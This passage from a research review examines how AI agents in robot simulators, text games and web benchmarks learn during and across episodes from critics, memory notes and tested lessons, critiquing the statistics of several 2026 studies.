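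*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest, but it uses text games and updates the model's weights. A language model attempts a game, writes a reflection, tries again and then trains on the results. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, the model learned more slowly when it could not keep its reflections for later episodes. Replacing the reflections with a record of the first attempt and a general instruction to improve harmed learning much more.

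With a different model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the version without memory did slightly better than the full method. The paper suggests that wrong lessons had accumulated. The comparison didn't include a version with neither component, so it can't show whether a critic's comments help an agent more if it can store them.

### Telling a stalled robot what to do next

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restored saved states to measure a critic's immediate help. They used two robot policies in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The policies completed 79% and 86% of single jobs, such as opening a cabinet, but often stalled on tasks that combined several. The researchers collected 500 states in which no subgoal had changed for 320 steps. They then continued the same policy from each state six times under each of several instructions, with matched random seeds.

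One original instruction asked the robot to put a croissant in a pan and then turn on the stove. With instructions like this, 97% of the continuations made no further progress in the next 320 steps. When the instruction named only the next unfinished step, the robot completed a subgoal 4.6 times as often, a gain of 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%. The shorter instruction helped, but nearly nine in ten continuations still completed no subgoal, so the paper's claim that it "resolves the stall" is too strong.

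The content of the instruction mattered. Paraphrasing the original instruction made little difference, and naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish than leaving the instruction unchanged.

In the main test, a program read the simulator to identify the right step. A VLM coach that saw only the robot's camera images achieved 91% of the same gain. The coach had an easier job than the one in *Heed*, where the result was near chance, because it received a list of the task's steps, already worded to suit the policy, and had to choose one. The robot also needed a plan, which a VLM can supply, more than it needed information about the kitchen.

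The policy did not learn from this help, because it kept no notes and its weights stayed fixed. Without the coach, it would have gone back to its old behaviour, although perhaps from a better position.

When the coach chose the instructions for whole episodes, about 43 times in each, success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. The coached robot completed 28.7% of the episodes that it had failed alone, which adds about 15 successes per 100 episodes. It must therefore have failed about 21 of the 47 that it had completed alone. Applied to whole episodes, the formula above has $e = 0.53$, $\rho = 0.29$ and $\sigma = 0.43$. The values of $\rho$ and $\sigma$ probably overstate the coach's influence, because running the policy twice without a coach would also turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures.

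In CoachSI's other main result, fine-tuning raised the policy's score from 47.4% to 59.3%. Tao and colleagues ran the coached policy in separate kitchens and kept 694 successful runs. They replaced the coach's instructions with the original ones, trained the policy on the result, and tested it without the coach in new kitchens. Training on an equal amount of data from the policy's own unassisted successes raised the score to only 51.9%, and training on extra human demonstrations raised it to only 49.4%.

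This is good evidence that coaching can produce useful training data, but the model improved between episodes, through changes to its weights. The 59.3% came from data collected with a coach that could read the simulator's state, and the figure was 56.8% with a coach that saw only images. In *ESI* (2026), a teacher similarly corrects the robot during an episode, and the system updates its prompts, skills and weights between rounds.

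### Reflection and training in the same episode

In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) train the agent during the episode itself. Their method, Reflective Test-Time Planning, is meant for robots that must recover from mistakes in long household tasks without a reset.

Before each step, the agent samples several candidate actions. A second model comments on each one and scores it from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring action. A third model then compares the scene before and after and gives its own score and comment, which go into the prompt for the next action. After a set number of steps, or at a milestone such as leaving a room, the third model rescores earlier actions based on what happened later.

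Suppose the robot puts a cup in a cupboard and the action scores 90. Later the cup turns out to block the only space large enough for a pot, and the score drops to 20. The method converts a score $s$ into a reward

$$r = \frac{2s}{100} - 1$$

so the reward changes from 0.8 to −0.6. Training then makes the action less likely in that situation and teaches the second model to anticipate the revised judgment.

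Scoring several candidates uses extra computation at every step, and an agent that learned nothing would benefit from it equally at the start and end of the episode. The comment in the prompt covers only one step, and the agent retains lessons from earlier steps through the weight updates.

Hong and colleagues report large gains over other methods on two benchmarks that they designed. In their ablations, the gains appeared only when the agent reflected both before and after acting and training updated both the action model and the scoring model. Reflection with frozen weights therefore doesn't seem to have been enough.

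Training also makes a critic's mistakes more harmful. If the third model misjudges an action, training writes the mistake into the agent's weights, and erasing the agent's notes won't remove it. To measure what the agent learned, an experimenter could run it from the same saved state with the original weights and with the updated ones, without scoring candidates in either run.

### Asking for help only when unsure

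The coach in CoachSI intervened at every decision, including those that the robot would have got right. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) have an agent consult its critic only when the agent is uncertain. The agent and the critic are the same model with different prompts. These agents work in text, so the results apply only indirectly to VLMs.

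At each step, the harness calculates how probable the model considers each permitted action. It then computes an uncertainty score,

$$S = \bar{H} + \mathbb{1}[m < 0.2]$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to run from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when all actions are equally likely. The margin $m$ is the difference between the log probabilities of the top two actions, and the last term adds 1 when they are nearly tied. If $S$ exceeds 0.4, the critic reviews the situation and can replace the action. In one household task, the agent stood at a sofa holding a pillow that belonged there. The entropy was only 0.20, but the margin was 0.06, so the score was 1.20. The critic suggested putting the pillow down before looking for another.

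On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the full system succeeded 78.3% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 24.6% for a basic agent without a critic. Consulting the critic at every step used about five times as many tokens and gave worse results. Park and colleagues report both 62.0% and 74.8% for what seems to be this same condition. The full system helped stronger actors much less. With a 14-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.2% to 82.1%.

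The system also learned across episodes. After every ten successes, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the actor on the actions from its successful episodes, including those the critic had suggested. The success rate rose from 71% in the early episodes to 75% in the middle ones and 83% in the late ones. Calls to the critic fell from 2.85 per episode to 2.18 and then 1.10.

The order of the tasks could explain part of this trend. Park and colleagues shuffled the order twice, but they report only total success, which stayed within half a point of the original. That total doesn't show whether success still rose from early to late episodes after the shuffling. If the easier tasks came last in the default order, shuffling the tasks would change when the agent succeeded without necessarily changing how often. In the web benchmark that Ye and colleagues examined, the default order can produce a strong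 trend by itself.

The rise could also be chance. With about 45 episodes in each phase, the standard error of the difference between 71% and 83% is about 9 points. Success also rose across the three phases on two other benchmarks, by about 4 and 6 points, so neither chance nor a lucky order explains all three very convincingly. Running the original actor without updates on the same sequence would be a better check.

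An agent can call the critic less often without making better decisions, because training a model on actions it has already taken tends to make it more confident. This lowers the uncertainty score whether or not the actions are right. The score fell over time only in successful episodes and rose from 1.13 to 1.30 in failed ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses mistakes the actor makes confidently.

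### Mistakes that advice cannot repair

In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner usually can't be moved out, even with feedback from a critic. In *PIVOT*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes of this kind with a small VLM in five environments, including Sokoban, navigation and robot manipulation. For each failed run, they looked for the pivot step, the first action after which the agent could no longer finish the task in its remaining steps. They then restored the environment to just before that action and gave the model one more try.

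Without any hint, the new attempt earned a higher return than the old one in 3.3% to 56.6% of failed runs, depending on the environment. Hints that the model wrote for itself changed this share by less than 2.6 percentage points. With hints from a larger model, the share was 0.3 to 3.5 points higher than with self-written ones. When Zhou and colleagues restored the state one step later, after the mistake, the share dropped on four tasks, including Sokoban, where it fell from 3.3% to 0.9%.

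Zhou and colleagues conclude that restoring the state accounts for most of the recovery. This holds for their experiment, but every hint came with a restored state, so they did not measure the effect of a hint alone. The drop after a one-step delay also follows largely from the definition of the pivot step, since the task is normally impossible from that point on. Some recoveries are probably luck, because only failed runs got a second attempt. A run may also earn a higher return and still fail the task.

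Advice after the pivot step comes too late for an agent that can't reset its environment. The robots in CoachSI had stalled in states from which they could often still finish the task, so a sentence of text could help them. A critic meant to prevent irreversible mistakes has to act before they happen, when it has less evidence that anything is wrong.

### Removing the critic

An agent may judge its own actions correctly and still fail to act on those judgments. In *S3Gym*, a benchmark of seven text games, agents first explore freely, testing their own behaviour and judging the results. The benchmark then evaluates them on held-out games. The agents carry their experience forward as raw history, as a summary with scores, or through training.

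Improvement was "neither automatic nor uniform." Summaries worked well when a few strategic rules captured the experience, but raw history was often better when success depended on exact details. Training produced large gains in some games and severe losses in others. Because exploration and evaluation are separate, these results concern improvement across episodes. However, an agent that turns a critic's comments into notes during one run must also choose between recording details and writing general rules.

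Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, found that a model can succeed after a critique and fail again on the same problem when the critique is withdrawn. To address this, they trained one text model to act as both solver and critic. When a critique leads to a successful new attempt, the method removes the critique from the prompt and trains on the attempt with a weight for each token:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi(y \mid q, c)}$$

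Here $\pi(y \mid q)$ is the probability of the token $y$ given the problem $q$ and the text so far, and $\pi(y \mid q, c)$ is its probability when the model also sees the critique $c$. A token whose probability is 0.9 with the critique and 0.09 without it gets a weight of 0.1. Training therefore puts little weight on parts of the attempt that depended heavily on the critique.

After training, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 90.5% of ALFWorld tasks without the critic and 95.0% with it. On WebShop, an online shopping simulation, the figures were 76.0% and 78.5%. The model therefore no longer depended heavily on the critic. These gaps may even overstate the critic's value, because the model also got another attempt at each failed task when it received feedback. Replacing the critic with models of 20 and 32 billion parameters changed success by at most 1.5 points, which would be expected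 if a larger model with the same view has little to add.

It is less clear how much the critic contributes to the learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques had already raised the model's ALFWorld score from 38.0% to 82.5%, and an earlier method with a fixed critic also reached 90.5%.

Park and colleagues ran a removal test of this kind too. They froze the actor before and after its fine-tuning and measured its success with and without the critic:

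| Actor | Critic off | Critic on |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.6% | 72.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 45.7% | 80.3% |

The actor seems to have improved by 8 points when tested with the critic on, but it improved by 21 with the critic off. The critic had been correcting the actor's early mistakes, so it hid much of what the actor learned. The trained actor still lost nearly 35 points when Park and colleagues removed the critic, even though there had been only 1.18 critic calls per episode. Unassisted success also rose on 140 held-out tasks, from 25.7% to 43.4%.

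The same test could work within one episode of a VLM agent with frozen weights. An experimenter would let a critic assist the agent until step $t$, then switch the critic off and run the memory-erasure test from that step. This would measure $\Delta_t$ without outside help. Repeating the test with the critic on would give the missing comparison of critic and memory.

The agent should keep the comments it has already received, because they are part of its experience. Its prompt may need a small change so that it doesn't wait for advice that won't come.

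This design measures everything the agent learned by step $t$, including lessons it would have learned without a critic. To isolate the critic's contribution, the experimenter could also run an agent without a critic, then test each agent's notes separately from the same saved state. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) uses a related procedure in Minecraft. It freezes what an agent has retained and tests it in a reset world with a standard inventory. If the notes from the run with a critic lead to a lower score than the notes from the run without one, the critic has misled the agent, and its continuing corrections may have hidden the harm.

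## Persistent memory in robot simulators and task streams

Notes can help an agent in two ways. A record tracks where the task stands, such as which packages the robot has already scanned, and loses its value when the task ends. A lesson, such as the fact that the gripper drops mugs held by the rim, can improve the agent's decision whenever the same choice comes up again.

The record and the lessons both count towards $\Delta_t$. If the blank agent gets a short summary of the current situation, that summary replaces the record, and any remaining gap comes from the lessons.

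### Keeping track of a task

In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) gave a robot a written record of its progress. A small VLM planner reads the overall instruction, the current camera image and its own previous note, then writes an updated note and a short command. A robot policy turns the command and the image into the next 30 movements, and the cycle repeats.

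The note stays short because the planner condenses finished work. While the robot is moving to a radio, the note might be "I am moving to the red radio on the coffee table." When the robot arrives, the planner shortens this to a few words in the past tense and adds that it will now pick up the radio.

A robot needs such a note when the camera image doesn't show what has already happened. A package in the gripper looks the same before and after scanning, so a policy that sees only the current image may skip the scan or repeat it. Xu and colleagues compared their system with the same type of policy working alone, and measured the average share of a task's stages that the robot completed:

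| Task | Policy alone | With planner and record |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio (simulated) | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Sort one package (simulated) | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Sort four packages (simulated) | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| Put a block on a plate (real robot) | 62.5% | 66.3% |

Neither model's weights changed during a run, so the robot learned no new movements. It did better by attempting the right step at the right time. In the radio task, the clearest example, the policy without a record picked up the radio and went straight to putting it back on the table. It completed that last stage in 10% of runs but never pressed the button. With the record, the robot pressed the button in 10% of runs.

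The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the record, because the comparison also added the planner, which Xu and colleagues had trained on labelled expert demonstrations. In the single-package task, success at the first stage, following the package, rose from 50% to 100%, although there is almost nothing to remember by then. Both systems succeeded 25% of the time at the last stage, placing the package in a bin. Keeping the planner but blanking the record before every decision would isolate the record's contribution.

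The real-robot result is weaker still. At each stage after the first, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the record and 10 of 20 without it. A record also can't help with physical precision. The planner often correctly identified that the robot still had to press the radio's button, but the robot missed the button.

Notes about failed grasps are somewhere between a record of events and a lesson. When the real robot failed to pick up the block, the planner could note the failure and tell the robot to reopen its gripper and try again. The policy alone sometimes stayed stuck until time ran out. The note changed what the robot did next, but it contained nothing about how to grasp the block better.

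### When the camera shows everything

In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team published a larger and better controlled test of memory, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*. The test used a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the planner, sending the robot policy a new command every eight seconds. Each trial lasted at most two minutes, enough for about 15 commands.

The team used five short tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and five long ones, such as putting three cubes into one cup. Five reasoning tasks had indirect instructions, such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl." The robot attempted each task 200 times, so every percentage below summarises 1,000 trials. In one experiment, the team varied how many past steps the planner could see:

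| History | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 76.8% | 59.9% | 74.3% |
| 3 steps | 75.8% | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| 5 steps | 76.1% | 57.8% | 72.2% |
| Whole episode | 76.5% | 59.0% | 72.8% |

The shortest history scored highest in every column, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Seeing more of the episode evidently did not help. The experiment had no condition without history, so a single step may have supplied whatever was useful.

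In another experiment, a VLM condensed the experience into two or three bullet points about what the robot policy could and could not do. To write them, it received each command, whether the command had worked, and a description of the resulting scene. The summaries covered the last step, the current episode so far, or ten earlier episodes of the same task:

| Summary | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
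|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Last step | 74.6% | 52.6% | 72.8% |
| Current episode | 71.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| Ten earlier episodes | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

The team describes the effect of summarizing the current episode as neutral to negative. The clearest loss was on short tasks, where these summaries lowered success by about 4 points, or three standard errors. On reasoning tasks, they raised success by 3 points, which could be chance. Summaries of earlier episodes helped more reliably, adding nearly 4 points on short tasks and 8 on reasoning tasks.

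The effects on long tasks are uncertain because the standard setup, with three steps of history and no summary, scored 58.2% in one experiment and 52.4% in the other. Adding summaries of earlier episodes gave a gain of 7.6 points over the lower score but only 1.8 over the higher one. The team's evidence that in-episode summaries hurt on long tasks has the same weakness, because it compares scores across the two experiments. The standard setup's scores on short and reasoning tasks are identical in both experiments, so those results don't have this problem.

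The tasks themselves largely explain why history was of so little use. The camera shows which cubes are in the cup and which are still on the table. If the current observation $o$ reveals the true state $x$, then the history $h$ adds no information about it:

$$P(x \mid o, h) = P(x \mid o)$$

A record is redundant when the state is already visible. The standard setup made the state even more visible by giving the planner a text description based on the simulator's data about which objects were touching.

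A lesson could still help, because a picture of the table doesn't show which commands the policy handles badly. But one episode gives the planner at most about 15 commands to learn from, compared with up to 150 across ten episodes. And if the planner discovers a better wording 90 seconds into a trial, it has only 30 seconds left to use it. In the ten-episode condition, the planner had the lesson from the start of each trial.

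The team restricts its conclusion to fully observable table-top tasks. If a robot has to remember what it saw inside closed kitchen cupboards, or which packages it has already scanned, the history could be much more valuable than it was here. Coding agents in *EdgeBench*, which work with more material than fits in view, gained from a larger context window, although mostly in the first two hours.

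The team also tested the planner with a scripted controller that carried out commands almost perfectly when they contained verbs and nouns it recognised, and otherwise did nothing. On a set of difficult long tasks, the full system succeeded about 95% of the time. Removing parts of it, including memory, reduced success, in the worst case to almost zero. The planner's memory may therefore be no less important with a more capable controller, especially one that accepts only certain wordings.

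### Lessons carried between separate tasks

The improvement from the ten-episode summaries counts as improvement across episodes, because the robot started again before each trial. In most research on agents that learn lessons, the agent likewise works through a stream of tasks, each with its own start and end, and carries only its notes from one task to the next. A stream of 800 tasks is 800 episodes, even if the agent completes them all in one run.

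In an August 2026 study, Ye and colleagues re-examined two methods for learning from such a stream. In Agent Workflow Memory, a model turns each successful attempt into a reusable procedure, and the agent sees all stored procedures during every later task. ReasoningBank draws more general advice from both successes and failures and retrieves only the pieces that seem relevant.

The researchers ran each method three times on three benchmarks of tasks in a web browser: WebArena, VisualWebArena, which also requires the agent to understand images, and SCUBA, which uses business software. GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and wrote the notes. After each task, it learned whether it had really succeeded. Earlier studies had relied on another model's opinion, which Ye and colleagues found unreliable. These are the average success rates in the default task order:

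| Method | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |

Even the 1.5-point gain on WebArena could be due to chance ($p = 0.23$). The original studies reported larger gains with older models. ReasoningBank, for example, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% on a subset of the same size without any memory, so much of the information in the notes may have been redundant for it.

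Shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's small gain on WebArena into the 4.5-point loss described earlier. In one of the two shuffled orders, the agent succeeded on 54.8% of tasks without memory, 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory. Across WebArena and VisualWebArena, performance fell significantly in six of the eight combinations of method, benchmark and shuffled order. An agent without memory starts every task afresh, so task order shouldn't affect its average, and the losses must come from the notes.

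### How the default order acts as a curriculum

The default order helps because WebArena's early tasks are easier, so the agent fails less at the start and stores fewer wrong lessons. For example, an agent might draw a wrong lesson from 10% of its successes and 50% of its failures. If it passes 75% of its first 40 tasks, it stores about 8 wrong lessons from 30 successes and 10 failures. If it passes only 55% in a shuffled order, it stores about 11 from 22 successes and 18 failures.

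Both orders might produce about the same number of wrong lessons over the whole stream, but a wrong lesson from the tenth task can affect nearly 800 later tasks, while one from the 700th can affect only about 100. The default order puts the easy tasks first, so the agent's notes are better early on, when they can affect the most later tasks.

This can't be the full explanation, because Agent Workflow Memory ignores failures and still did worse after shuffling. Shuffling also breaks up any groups of similar tasks, where notes from one task would help with the next. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping similar tasks together but presenting the groups from hardest to easiest.

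Ye and colleagues also read the notes ReasoningBank produced. In many, the advice was to use a website's programming interface, although the agent could only operate a browser. In others, it was to ask the user for confirmation, which was impossible in the test and could leave the agent waiting until time ran out. In another case, the agent had to find a product for someone who grinds their teeth. It advised seeing a dentist, failed, and stored a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance.

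On map tasks, the site sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave an acceptable answer, so the agent stored the formula as a strategy. The earlier in a run the agent stored the formula, the more often it used it afterwards. Chance events like this help explain why identical runs produced different results.

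Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model the scoring criteria for the finished task, error messages from failed clicks and typing, and instructions not to recommend actions the browser didn't allow. The agent never saw the scoring criteria while working. With all three additions, ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 percentage points in the other.

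Both results remained below the 54.8% achieved without memory, so poor feedback explains only part of the drop. Ye and colleagues put the overall recovery at 31% of the drop, but the share depends on the starting point used. In the first shuffled order, the 2.9 points gained are more than half of the 5.0 points lost by adding memory.

### How an error survives the deletion of a note

The map formula spread because the agent kept retrieving the same note. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026) describes a loop between rules and runs in which an error can return even after someone has deleted the note that introduced it. The paper calls this error reproduction.

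Suppose an agent in a household game searches every cabinet before it heats an egg in the microwave. The search is unnecessary, but the agent succeeds and writes a rule to check the cabinets before heating food. In later tasks it follows the rule, wastes some steps and usually still succeeds, so its log now contains several successful runs that began with a cabinet search. When the agent next looks for patterns in its log, it concludes that successful heating tasks start this way and stores this as a new rule. Deleting the original rule would leave the new rule and the misleading runs in place.

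The paper breaks one round of this process into three probabilities. It calls a rule "flagged" if tasks in which the agent retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than other tasks. The chance that the agent writes and stores a flagged rule after reading runs influenced by an earlier flagged rule is

$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

where $q$ is the chance that the agent reads such a run while writing a rule, $\alpha$ is the chance that the resulting rule is also flagged, and $\eta$ is the chance that the harness stores it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 18% for each rule the agent writes. Removing the affected runs from the log would lower $q$, and checking new rules before storing them would lower $\eta$.

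The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, sets $\eta$ to zero. The harness keeps complete records of past runs and their outcomes, but no rules. For each new task, the agent either reads similar past runs or has a model write fresh advice from them. The harness chooses based on what worked on similar tasks, and deletes any advice afterwards. Errors in old runs can still get into new advice, so this weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it.

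The researchers compared several kinds of memory with three open models and three text benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent learned from 50 training tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The final success rates, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, were:

| What the agent stores | Average success |
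|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Past runs and rules | 49.3% |
| Past runs | 53.5% |
| Past runs, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory beat having none, so the paper's title is true only in a limited sense. In seven of the nine combinations, agents that stored rules did worse than agents that stored only past runs. In some cases, memory lowered performance. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, the agent succeeded 9.4% of the time with no memory and 7.2% of the time with both past runs and rules.

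A more direct comparison used temporary advice in both conditions, but in one of them the harness also stored the advice for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Advice deleted | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Llama-4-Scout scored 29.3% on ALFWorld without memory, so storing the advice eliminated the entire benefit. This is good evidence against keeping advice indefinitely, at least for a weak model. It is weaker evidence for error reproduction, because old advice can also do harm by distracting the agent with instructions meant for a different task.

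The paper's evidence for the loop itself is a correlation. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks. Those rules, and any new ones based on the same tasks, would then be associated with failure even if correct. A better test would insert a known false rule, delete it after a few tasks, and count how often it returned.

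The researchers did insert false rules in a smaller experiment, but only to measure their immediate effect. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps. It succeeded on 23% without any rules, 40% with useful ones and 20% with false ones. It therefore failed only about one more task with false rules than with none. If that result is typical, much of the harm from a wrong rule may build up over many tasks.

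### Testing a lesson before keeping it

In the same paper, having GPT-5.5 check each new rule before an agent stored it had mixed results. Success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% with the check. But when the researchers added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that a strong model approves can evidently still make the agent worse.

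*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) proposed testing each lesson in practice. Its method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, requires a lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what effect this should have, and to include a program that can check the result. For example, one lesson applies when a user asks for a round-trip flight with specific dates. The agent should set the trip type and fill in both dates before searching, and the program checks the booking database.

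The harness adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it. By default, it uses 8 tasks on which the lesson should help, 16 that might tempt the agent to misuse it, and 16 that the agent could already solve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lesson enters permanent memory only if

$$G \ge 0.03, \qquad P \le 0.05, \qquad D \le 0.01$$

Here $G$ is the average gain on the tasks where the lesson should help. $P$ is the share of the possible-misuse tasks on which the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear. $D$ is the average loss on the tasks already solved. If a useful lesson fails only in situations that a narrower condition would exclude, the harness rewrites the condition once and tests it again.

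With 16 possible-misuse tasks, a single failure makes $P$ equal to 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all 16. A lesson that goes wrong on 10% of such tasks would still pass about 19% of the time, because $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$. The test also depends on a person or model identifying the relevant ways to misuse the lesson.

In one analysis, the harness accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that improved performance enough on the tasks where they should help but caused harm elsewhere. A system that judged lessons only by their benefits would have kept these 101. They failed on an average of 22.8% of the possible-misuse tasks, compared with 1.28% for the accepted lessons. The 1.28% figure seems inconsistent with the default of 16 tasks and no failures allowed, so this analysis may have used more tests.

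Tang and colleagues report results for agents built on many different models. The fairest comparison is with ACE, a method that keeps adding to a written playbook, because both used DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Measure | ACE | Tested lessons |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena success | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| AppWorld goals completed | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| Failures on possible-misuse tests | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Stored lessons that later did harm | 7.9% | 3.6% |

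The method rejects lessons that fail possible-misuse tests, which partly explains its lower failure rate on such tests, so the other measures are more informative. When Tang and colleagues removed these tests, the share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and WebArena success fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the checking programs with a model's judgment lowered WebArena success to 36.7%, so a model's judgment seems to be a poor substitute for observing what a lesson does.

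It is less clear that the method would help a stronger agent. Its best WebArena score is 15 points below what GPT-5-mini achieved without memory in the study by Ye and colleagues, and at that level the gains from both methods they tested had nearly disappeared. Running tested lessons with a stronger model, and in several shuffled orders, would show whether their gains also disappear.

### From a stream of tasks to one long episode

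A record should matter more in a long episode than in any of these experiments. After 6,000 steps of Pokémon, the screen doesn't show which caves the player has already searched, and the steps in which the agent searched them are no longer in its context window. We can therefore infer little about such a run from the finding that history made no difference over two minutes at a fully visible table. Questions about the agent's surroundings could help establish whether its record is accurate.

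Some of the benefit from ten earlier episodes may carry over to a single continuous run. A run of several hours contains far more than 150 commands, so the agent has enough experience to learn which instructions its robot policy handles badly. These lessons remain useful because the policy stays the same all day. But the robot in the DeepMind experiment practised the same task ten times from fresh starts. In one continuous run, the agent may encounter a particular puzzle only once, and would then have no chance to use what it learned about that puzzle.

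Error reproduction should also occur within an episode, since it requires only that an agent write rules, act on them and draw new rules from the results. The Refiner in Continual Harness does this every 50 steps, reading a log that its earlier edits helped produce. Acting in a physical or simulated world can correct some errors quickly, because an agent that wrongly believes a passage is open will walk into a wall. A false note that the passage is closed can last much longer, like the one about the locked door. The effect is unlikely to be the same size for a VLM agent in a game as for small open models on text tasks.

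Random differences between identical runs should be at least as large in a long episode as in a stream of separate tasks, because early differences change the situations an agent faces later. Two web agents with different notes still receive the same next task, while two Pokémon agents with different notes soon have different creatures and are in different towns.

Task order also matters in Pokémon Red, which places easier opponents near the start. This helps an agent that writes notes as it plays, much as WebArena's default order helped the web agents. An agent in an office or a kitchen may face its hardest job in the first hour, so success in a game could overstate how well the same memory would work there.

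The remedies are harder to transfer because Anti-Persistence and the tests by Tang and colleagues both depend on knowing whether each task succeeded. A long episode has few clear task endings, although a harness could treat each battle or errand as a separate task. Testing a lesson also requires running the agent with and without it in dozens of situations. In a game emulator, the harness could do this in copies of saved states, but that would use part of the agent's budget. A robot in a real kitchen would have to test its lessons in a simulator or while it works.

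## Testing what an agent knows apart from how far it gets

An agent's progress can be a poor measure of what it has learned. A Pokémon agent that wanders at random may reach the exit of a cave and be unable to find it again. Another may have mapped the whole cave and noted which boulder blocks the way, but fail to push the boulder because it misreads where its character is standing. Milestone scoring ranks the first agent higher. An experimenter can find out what each agent has learned by asking it questions about the cave.

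Such knowledge probes allow the same comparison as $\Delta_t$, with answers in place of progress:

$$K_t = \mathbb{E}[c \mid h_t, M_t] - \mathbb{E}[c \mid h_0, M_0]$$

Here $c$ is the share of a fixed set of questions that the agent answers correctly. Strong creatures and easy stages can help the agent get further, but they don't help it answer the questions, so a positive $K_t$ is good evidence that the agent kept information from the run. The agent may still fail to act on that information.

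### Continuous play in generated games

*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both progress and knowledge in six role-playing games that GPT-5 had generated. At each step the agent reads a text description of where it is, what is nearby and how healthy its character is, then types a command, such as one to craft a plank. Because the games provide no images, the results apply only indirectly to VLM agents.

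A run lasts up to 500 steps with no reset. A character that dies returns to life and keeps its quest progress, but the agent has to remember where its belongings fell. The agent also has to discover unstated rules, such as that enemies are stronger between midnight and one in the morning.

Zhang and colleagues counted the stages of the main quest that the agent completed. They also asked it multiple-choice questions about the world, such as what a recipe requires or which areas connect, and tested its episodic memory with questions about its own past, such as what it had dropped and in what order it had acted. To measure exploration, they counted the objects it had collected and the types of action it had tried.

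They compared several forms of memory. One agent kept its full history in the context window, and another kept only the last five steps. A retrieval agent stored every step in a database and looked up five relevant ones before each action. These are single runs with GPT-5 on a game called Remnant, which has 24 stages and 83 types of object:

| Memory | Stages completed | World knowledge before | World knowledge after | Questions about own past | Objects collected |
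|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 3 | 36.5% | 71.3% | 91.8% | 18 |
| Retrieval and last five steps | 2 | 34.8% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 13 |
| Retrieval | 1 | 32.2% | 48.7% | 70.9% | 6 |
| Last five steps | 1 | 31.3% | 40.9% | 58.7% | 9 |
| None | 0 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 20.8% | 2 |

For the agent with its full history, $K_t$ was 34.8 percentage points at the end of the run, which is direct evidence that the agent acquired knowledge within one episode. Chance can't explain a gain that large, since GPT-5's scores before 13 different runs on this game ranged only from 29.6% to 36.5%. When Zhang and colleagues questioned this agent every 100 steps, its accuracy rose until step 300 and then levelled off, which they attribute to a lack of further exploration.

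The questions also showed differences that the stage count did not. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the short-term memory from 5 steps to 10 and then 20, world knowledge rose from 40.9% to 42.6% and then 49.6%, but the agent completed only one stage each time. The quest was hard enough that an agent could learn a good deal without finishing another stage, though a human tester completed nine stages in the same number of steps.

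Scores on questions about the agent's own past are harder to compare, because each agent is asked about a different run and an agent that does little has little to remember. In three runs of the retrieval agent with the same setup, this score ranged from 61.4% to 84.0%, and the highest came from the run with the least varied actions.

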